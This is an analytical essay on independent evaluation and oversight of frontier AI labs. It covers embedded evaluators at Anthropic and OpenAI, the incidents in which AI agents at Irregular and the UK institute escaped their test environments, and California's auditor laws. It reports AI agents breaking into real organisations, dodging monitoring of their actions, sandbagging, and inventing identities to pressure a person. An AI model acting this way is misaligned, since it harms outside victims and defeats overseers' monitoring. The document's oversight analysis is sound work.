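In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to answer a question about a model. For GPT-5, these evaluations included METR's time horizon measurement and the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks. OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards. Others could read the model's written reasoning, which might reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that its answers alone would not.

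A review of methods suits an experiment that outsiders can't run. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be highly capable in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the infrastructure to test this directly, so OpenAI did the training itself. Outside assessors, including METR, examined its methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

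Subject experts can contribute without knowing how to design a test. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, experts worked through their own biological scenarios with a version of the model that never refuses requests. They then scored how useful its guidance would be to an expert and to a novice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing it with independent methods. Confirmation takes fewer resources, but it starts from the experiments the developer thought of. If OpenAI had overlooked some way to make gpt-oss dangerous, the review would have caught it only if a reviewer happened to think of it.

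Under these arrangements, OpenAI reviewed and approved what evaluators published, to protect confidential information and check the facts. It offered to pay all of them, whatever they found, and some declined. Its contracts treated their own terms and the output of unreleased models as confidential. For example, METR's summary of the gpt-oss review had mentioned differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, to show how OpenAI had followed up on one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential (METR, 2025). The removal didn't change METR's conclusions, but readers lost some evidence about whether its advice had made a difference.

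Evaluators also had little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat time as a separate aspect of access, alongside the model and information, and warn that evaluators often get too little of all three. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, so an overseer still needs to ask which tests it left out.

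### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Unlike evaluators who get only a few days with a finished model, they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff.

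Both companies also signed the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This wording lets companies choose either, though auditors and evaluators do different work. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* points out that the accord gives no clear instructions for conducting the assessments. This leaves the companies to settle the details with the evaluators they choose.

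One of those details was who would control the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But two unnamed people in a Reuters report said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

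Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies feared that an evaluator's staff might take secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would protect secrets but make competent evaluators harder to find. NPR cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, so the best could soon all be committed to single companies, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside.

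### Anthropic's criteria and its three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced four conditions that an evaluator of the most advanced models should meet. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists them as expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence means owning no part of the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Access must include information about how Anthropic trains its models and how their safeguards work.

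The list covers competence, access and independence, which an overseer would ask about anyway. Freedom to publish matters to people outside the company, who learn only what the evaluator is allowed to tell them. As reported, the condition about expertise does not require a measured record, such as a detection rate. Anthropic did have some direct evidence of METR's expertise, since METR lists a three-week exercise from March 2026 in which one of its staff attacked the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

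Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. In the lowest tier, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.

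METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share those details when the need is strong enough. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

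Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks they were justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Previously, METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports largely by reading drafts and sending written questions. Talking with employees may reveal problems that METR would not have known to ask about.

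Unlike METR, SecureBio needs approval to publish, which affects what an overseer should conclude when a review doesn't appear. Suppose the auditor from the first section, who detects 70% of faults and raises false alarms 10% of the time, reviews a risk chapter with a 20% chance of containing a serious mistake. A clean review lowers that chance to 7.7%. This is true even if the company blocks every critical review and lets every clean one through, because the blocking doesn't affect the clean ones. But under that policy, if an overseer knows about a review and it never comes out, the chance of a mistake is 64%.

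The power to change a review does more damage. If the company got half of the critical reviews rewritten as clean ones, 130 of every 890 clean reviews (14.6%) would be on faulty chapters. A right of approval can easily become a power to change, since an evaluator that wants to publish has a reason to accept the company's edits. An overseer should therefore give a favourable SecureBio review somewhat less weight than a METR review of equal quality. Anthropic has announced the SecureBio review, so she can at least notice if it hasn't appeared, although it might only be late.

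### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September, a month before METR's team moved in, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. By mid-October, Anthropic's other evaluators all still had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

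Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR describes its purpose as promoting Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

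On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". More than 200 had signed by October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that it has no other significant business with them, and that it accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

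Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly, but the letter allows this as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings, and nothing suggests that it does. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, stresses that Anthropic itself thinks another way of paying would be better.

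Apart from its fee from Anthropic, Accenture presumably earns money when companies adopt Claude, and a damaging report would make Claude harder to sell. That could give Accenture a reason to soften its findings, even if a consulting firm that large doesn't need the fee.

Anthropic argues that Accenture is a suitable evaluator because it knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge is relevant to testing safeguards, where another team can check the results by repeating the attacks, so an overseer doesn't need to trust Accenture much. It is less relevant to judging whether a model conceals its aims or whether Anthropic keeps its promises. On those questions, an overseer would have to rely largely on Accenture's judgement, which its business partnership with Anthropic gives her reason to doubt.

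### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried close access on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found, among other things, a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

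On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI systems and how to evaluate them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The table draws on thezvi, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training.

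| Evaluator | Question | Access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, staff chosen by OpenAI | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted |
| METR | How did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing checks miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not given | Not given |
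| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Six weeks | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not given | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

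Apollo's team of six will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims depend on each other. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, finding no attempts in OpenAI's records would be weak evidence that there were none. An overseer should therefore read Apollo's answer about detectability before its answer about internal use.

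Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, during which a model might learn that cheating earns rewards. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the one training run it can examine, which makes this an independent evaluation in OpenAI's earlier sense. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on what it will cover.

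Transluce's task is closer to a review of methods, since it will judge the quality and coverage of tests that OpenAI wrote. This is useful because a gap in the tests would make good results misleading for every model tested. But Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so its public findings may leave out the most advanced models.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an outside check. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an overseer outside the company shouldn't treat Goodfire as a fourth independent evaluator.

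### Questions that nobody was given

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Anthropic, by contrast, says embedded evaluators can verify its safety commitments, and METR may publish on Anthropic's practices.

Nobody has the job of investigating incidents either. METR had asked to do this and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general called the attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An evaluator with access to internal records could help establish how many of the 80 were serious.

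METR had also proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. A single training run, even the largest, can't show how OpenAI's other models behave. OpenAI and Transluce intend to examine how test results affect the decision to release a model in early 2027, when Transluce would carry out a second assessment lasting about eight weeks.

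OpenAI limited this first phase to alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The phase would therefore help OpenAI assess concealed misbehaviour, but it wouldn't help with biological weapons and would help only a little with how long a model can work unsupervised. On those two questions, OpenAI would still depend on in-house tests and short evaluations before release, like SecureBio's four days with Astra.

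OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says more embedded work will follow. It also says they support its commitments under the White House accord, which thezvi finds plausible because the accord requires so little in detail. Altman pledged employee-level access, which is more than the accord requires. thezvi points out that the announcement did not mention this pledge, and that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. He still thinks the four evaluators are good choices and the work is worth doing. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who called the collaborations a reasonable first step but thought METR's part was extremely narrow.

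### Staff contact, redactions and three dismissals

The limits on whom evaluators can talk to have drawn some of the sharpest criticism. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with, and Apollo has to send any follow-up about confidential information through the company. Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on so much of it, including, in many cases, who is on the evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

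OpenAI responds that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It says it developed the rules with input from the evaluators, and that the field has no standard rules yet. The security concern is reasonable, because a leak of unreleased models or training methods could help an attacker as well as a competitor. But it is a better reason to limit what employees may disclose than to choose which employees an evaluator meets. If an employee who knows about an ignored warning isn't on the list, Apollo can't ask her about it and may never learn that she exists.

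Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims by one employee. It also means readers should pay close attention to any refusals Apollo reports.

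The terms on redactions are better than in the summer. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or ask it to redact a finding, just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which the researchers in the July pilot could not do. These terms are fairly close to METR's at Anthropic. But both companies can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and Anthropic did so on a large scale in METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed. That study shows how much a company may consider too sensitive to publish. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said it was separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how the embedded team's terms will work out.

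OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three have criticised the new agreements, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants and retreats from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that when he asked colleagues why evaluators had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it publicly, nobody had a good answer.

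The three know OpenAI's dealings with evaluators firsthand, but they also have a grievance. If they broke a reasonable rule, OpenAI may have been right to dismiss them, since no company could share secrets with evaluators if its staff ignored the limits. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who watched three colleagues lose their jobs over what they told outsiders will probably say less to Apollo, and may leave out things that OpenAI would have been happy to share. Clear written rules about what staff can say would reduce this effect, as would the private staff interviews METR proposed in October.

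### Developers who choose their own assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide who evaluates them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Letting developers choose their evaluators can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. A developer that has worked with several evaluators knows better than the public which ones find the most faults, and it can invite the others. An evaluator that wants another invitation also has a reason to be agreeable. METR had criticised part of an Anthropic risk report in May and helped find holes in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, and both companies invited it back, so they don't seem to be looking for weak evaluators. But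 a developer can still pick a strong evaluator and give it a question whose answer won't hurt the developer much.

An evaluator chosen by someone other than the AI company might still have ties to it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. NPR reports that METR has disclosed some personal ties, including staff who have close relationships with people at AI companies and an office building it shares with some of those companies' employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, thinks some overlap is unavoidable because people with the right expertise will have met during their careers.

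If he is right, an overseer who rejected every evaluator with a personal tie would be left with less competent ones. She could instead look for evaluators with different ties. She would learn more from a report by METR and one by a group with no links to the same circle than from two reports from the same building, even if the second group were a little less skilled. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who welcomed embedded evaluators, similarly warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

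### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on the premises, where they can spot dangerous ones before the public suffers. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

The comparison with a resident bank examiner holds best for access, since METR's team can follow decisions as Anthropic makes them instead of reading about them afterwards. It fails on authority, because American bank examiners work for the government, which sends them whether or not the bank likes it. The law entitles them to see the bank's records, and if they find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to do anything.

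An evaluator can still be independent when the company it examines pays it, provided the company can't set the fee, withhold it or give it to a friendlier examiner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, supervises America's national banks and gets most of its money from fees on them. Anthropic could do any of these three things with Accenture, subject to their contract. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, which would be closer to the way bank supervision is funded.

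METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner, whose reports on individual banks are confidential. An examiner can be effective without publishing because the agency can act on what it learns. METR influences Anthropic mainly by informing the public, so heavy redactions would weaken its influence more than confidentiality weakens an examiner's.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. They will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents, he says, whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both could be right, since six people can learn a lot about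 a few subjects without being able to audit the whole company.

In the Hugging Face investigation, six people working full time would have needed almost five weeks to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files at a minute each. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, and according to Mother Jones they handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An embedded team will probably have to do the same, so it should state in its reports which material people read and which only an AI read.

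Krell also mentions the decades of practice behind bank examinations. Embedded evaluators have almost no such experience yet. On 23 November, METR's publication list included no report attributed to its embedded team at Anthropic. If OpenAI's evaluators started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end on 28 December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.

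## When a skilled evaluator was trusted to contain its own tests

Embedded evaluators work on a developer's own systems, but in tests of hacking skill the developer often hands its model to an outside firm, which runs it in an environment the firm has built. The firm must both measure how well the model can break into computers and keep it away from other people's computers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all relied on a firm called Irregular to do both, and models from all four broke into real systems during its tests.

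Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company from Tel Aviv. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that the company raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Its clients had good reason to trust its measurements. During 2025 Irregular tested the hacking skill of several Claude models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Anthropic and OpenAI described or cited its work in the documents they published with their models. It had also published a method for scoring the difficulty of hacking challenges.

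None of this showed that Irregular could contain a model. Its publications from those years include a paper with Anthropic on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves, but none of the summaries on its publications page mentions keeping a model under test from reaching outsiders. So Irregular had jurisdiction over hacking skill, but on containment it had access and no published record of competence. Its famous clients were little evidence that it could contain a model, unless one of them had tested the isolation before signing up.

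### Four disclosures of one fault

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular's environment was connected to the internet, although Anthropic and OpenAI both believed it was offline and the models' instructions said so. In a few runs, a model went online and attacked real organisations.

Anthropic found this out because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company saw signs of internet access on 23 July, the first day of the search, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the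 organisations concerned. Six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed contained a break-in. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Irregular then told its other clients. The table shows what each developer disclosed.

| Developer | Date of disclosure | Outsiders whose systems its models entered | How the developer learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a fourth incident on 9 September | Three organisations, plus an unstated number in the fourth incident | Its own review |
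| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | Irregular, on 29 July |
| Meta | 5 August | One organisation | Irregular, in late July |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | Irregular, in late July |

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) both named Irregular in their statements. Meta didn't say which model was involved, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) names the model and adds that the test environment was meant to be isolated. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue.

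The table's entries add up to at least eight victims, but the real number may be lower because some victims probably appear more than once. Irregular says that models from several clients attacked the same website, whose name happened to match that of a fictional company in one test.

Anthropic's first count missed a fourth incident, from January, in an evaluation built by the same partner. Its search had left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, going well beyond its hacking tests, and found no other incidents as serious. It has also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and transcripts.

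Other clients could not easily have learned of the problem from Irregular. When a reporter asked on 7 August whether the fault had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the firm would not say (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular says it timed its own report to respect its clients' disclosure processes. That is a normal courtesy, but it meant that an overseer considering hiring the firm in August could not find out its full record on containment.

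### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, in which the model helped a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Staff had checked the company's invented name but missed a little-known website that used it. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but internet access was on, and in a handful the model went to the real site.

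This explanation doesn't fit everything Anthropic reported, because Anthropic says its first three incidents each came from a different scenario and only one involved the matching name. The name explains why models picked that website, but not why they could reach the internet. Withdrawing one scenario would not help if several ran on machines with the same open connection. Irregular says it has fixed the underlying problem as well, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed that problem. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he says staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and cites human error and time pressure.

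Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. These are good reasons for a person reading transcripts to miss a break-in, but weaker reasons to miss the open connection, which was there whether or not a model used it.

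The firm also doubts that the episode reveals much about any particular model. Anthropic similarly said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its new Mythos 5 model had kept explaining away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

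Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe, so Mythos 5 is a case of auditors missing a natural fault. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run also missed the incident when Anthropic tried it out, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A safeguard that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's mistake, but a closed connection would have worked whatever the model believed.

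### The new conditions for outside tests

Anthropic kept its external cyber evaluations of unreleased models on hold while it wrote new rules. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the test environment. It had since resumed external evaluations, and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

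- Run tests in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic will consider exceptions where a test needs the internet.
- Before the evaluation, have the model itself look for ways out, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the challenge has a solution, since a model that can't complete its task may look for targets elsewhere.
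- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

The rules directly address what went wrong. Their weakness is that the evaluator does most of the checks on its own work, and a commitment to verify isolation doesn't show that anyone verified it. Anthropic also promised more rigorous checks of its suppliers, which would help if its staff test the environment themselves.

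OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and learns of incidents. Irregular says it has disabled the affected evaluation. It says it will also document each test's set-up with the client, and that it plans to recheck invented names before every run. It has formed an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

### The UK institute's open network

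The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in the same month, but it had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what they could do for a real attacker. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran two hacking challenges 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to the institute's figures in Cyber Daily. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

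The institute had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named some systems as off limits, but it had not told them what they were forbidden to do on the internet. Its technical report, as described by Out-Law, lists this omission among five possible contributing factors. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to the same report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). They were still serious, because Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real person into approving harmful software, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's later review found that the model was very hard to turn away from this once it had started.

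The institute did much better at detection than Irregular and its clients. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started, and contained the activity within about an hour. An Irregular environment had been open to the internet in January, and nobody noticed until July. The institute knew that its network was open, so it had more reason to monitor outgoing data.

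An overseer would have needed to ask the two evaluators different questions. Checking the connection would have exposed the fault at Irregular, where the environment did not match the plan. The same check would have found nothing wrong at the institute, where the environment was as planned, so there she would have had to ask what an agent was allowed to do online and who would stop it if it did something else.

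Lahav and the institute both argue that controlled internet access may be the best way to test some hacking skills, because real attackers use the internet. They have a point, but the access that makes a test more realistic can also make it harder to contain. An evaluator known for realistic tests has a professional reason to want a more open environment, so an overseer should ask it more about containment.

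### Evidence of containment an overseer could have demanded

A history without break-ins would have given the developers little evidence that an evaluator could contain its tests. If a model breaks into a real system in one run in 10,000, an evaluator that does 5,000 runs in an open environment has a 61% chance of causing no break-ins. Even if one occurred, the evaluator might not hear of it, since the organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins to their own systems.

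Testing the environment directly is much more informative. Someone working for the developer could have tried to reach an ordinary public website from the machines the model would use. This takes minutes and would have succeeded in any of the affected environments, exposing the fault before any model ran. The developer must run the test on the exact set-up planned for the evaluation and repeat it after any change.

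That test covers only routes someone thinks to try. To measure whether an evaluator notices a leak, an overseer could plant one, as researchers plant faults to test auditors. She could have a harmless program inside the environment try to contact a server she owns, without telling the evaluator's monitoring staff when. The isolation has failed if the message gets through, and the monitoring has failed if nobody stops or reports the program. Several drills would show her roughly how often the staff detect a leak and how long they typically take, which she couldn't infer from the firm's skill at scoring hackers.

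Anthropic now asks that the tested model be allowed to search for a way out, which adds a harder test. But if the model fails to escape, that is no stronger evidence than any other low score on a test for dangerous abilities.

If a fault is discovered later, an overseer also needs to know what happened. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests asking whether the evaluator could tell a client, three months later, if the client's runs had used a faulty configuration. The evaluator can do this only if it recorded the configuration for each run. Otherwise the client has to search the transcripts, as Anthropic did, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

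### Whether the developers were responsible

A critic could reply that the developers should never have left containment to Irregular. They supplied models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic also wrote the prompt that wrongly stated that there was no internet access, and it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) makes a similar argument. It mentions Irregular's error but treats the incident as raising questions about Meta's own containment, monitoring and rules for reducing safeguards. Anthropic seems to accept much of the argument, since it says it is making fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

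The reply is largely right about responsibility. A developer can hire a firm to run a dangerous test, but the people whose systems its model attacks never agreed to rely on that firm. The tight deadlines Lahav mentioned may also have come partly from the clients. But Irregular built the environment and was better placed than anyone to know whether it was closed, so it shares the blame with the developers.

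An overseer didn't need to trust Irregular as much on whether its tests were contained as on how well a model could hack. Measuring hacking skill takes specialists, and she may have no way to check their answer. But an ordinary network engineer can check for an open connection, and every developer involved employs many of them.

In-house tests would have needed such checks too. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed. When Anthropic searched its own internal tests, it also found that models had taken advantage of misconfigured environments, although none of these cases led to a break-in to an outside system. Someone other than the builder should try to get out of a test environment before a model does.

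## Rules that decide who counts as a competent auditor

Each of the four developers that hired Irregular could have checked the firm's isolation for itself, but it would have taken less work for one body to check once and tell them all. Patients rely on a similar arrangement when they pick a doctor, because a medical board has already examined everyone with a licence. A licence for AI auditors could spare overseers the same work if whoever grants it has tested the skill they need.

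On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. Under SB 813 the state will designate auditors it considers expert, and under AB 1405 it will run a public registry of auditors. An overseer can't use either yet, since the state has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designation and until 1 January 2029 to open the registry.

### Designation under SB 813

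SB 813 calls a designated auditor an "independent verification organization". In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), this means an auditor with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the methods for doing so. An applicant must send California's Government Operations Agency evidence of its competence, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and any documents the agency needs to check the application.

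The agency writes the criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An auditor may take payment from those companies at market rates, but no payment may depend on the results. (Anthropic's fee to Accenture would probably pass this test, though their joint business might not pass the one on conflicts.)

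A designated auditor must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance. The agency must also write suspension procedures that take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. If Irregular had held a designation, it could presumably have lost it on cybersecurity grounds.

Designation is therefore meant to certify competence, but its value depends on how applicants must demonstrate their expertise, which SB 813 does not specify. If the agency accepted staff qualifications and a description of methods, designation would mostly show that the holder knows the field's accepted methods, which was Goldman's reservation about credentials. The agency could also require applicants to look for planted faults and publish their detection rates, and an overseer would learn much more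 from those.

SB 813 does not provide for separate designations by subject, so an auditor could earn its designation through good work on hacking and then cite it when bidding to assess biological risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme that would avoid this by adding endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment. An overseer could then see from an auditor's certificate which subjects it has been judged competent to assess.

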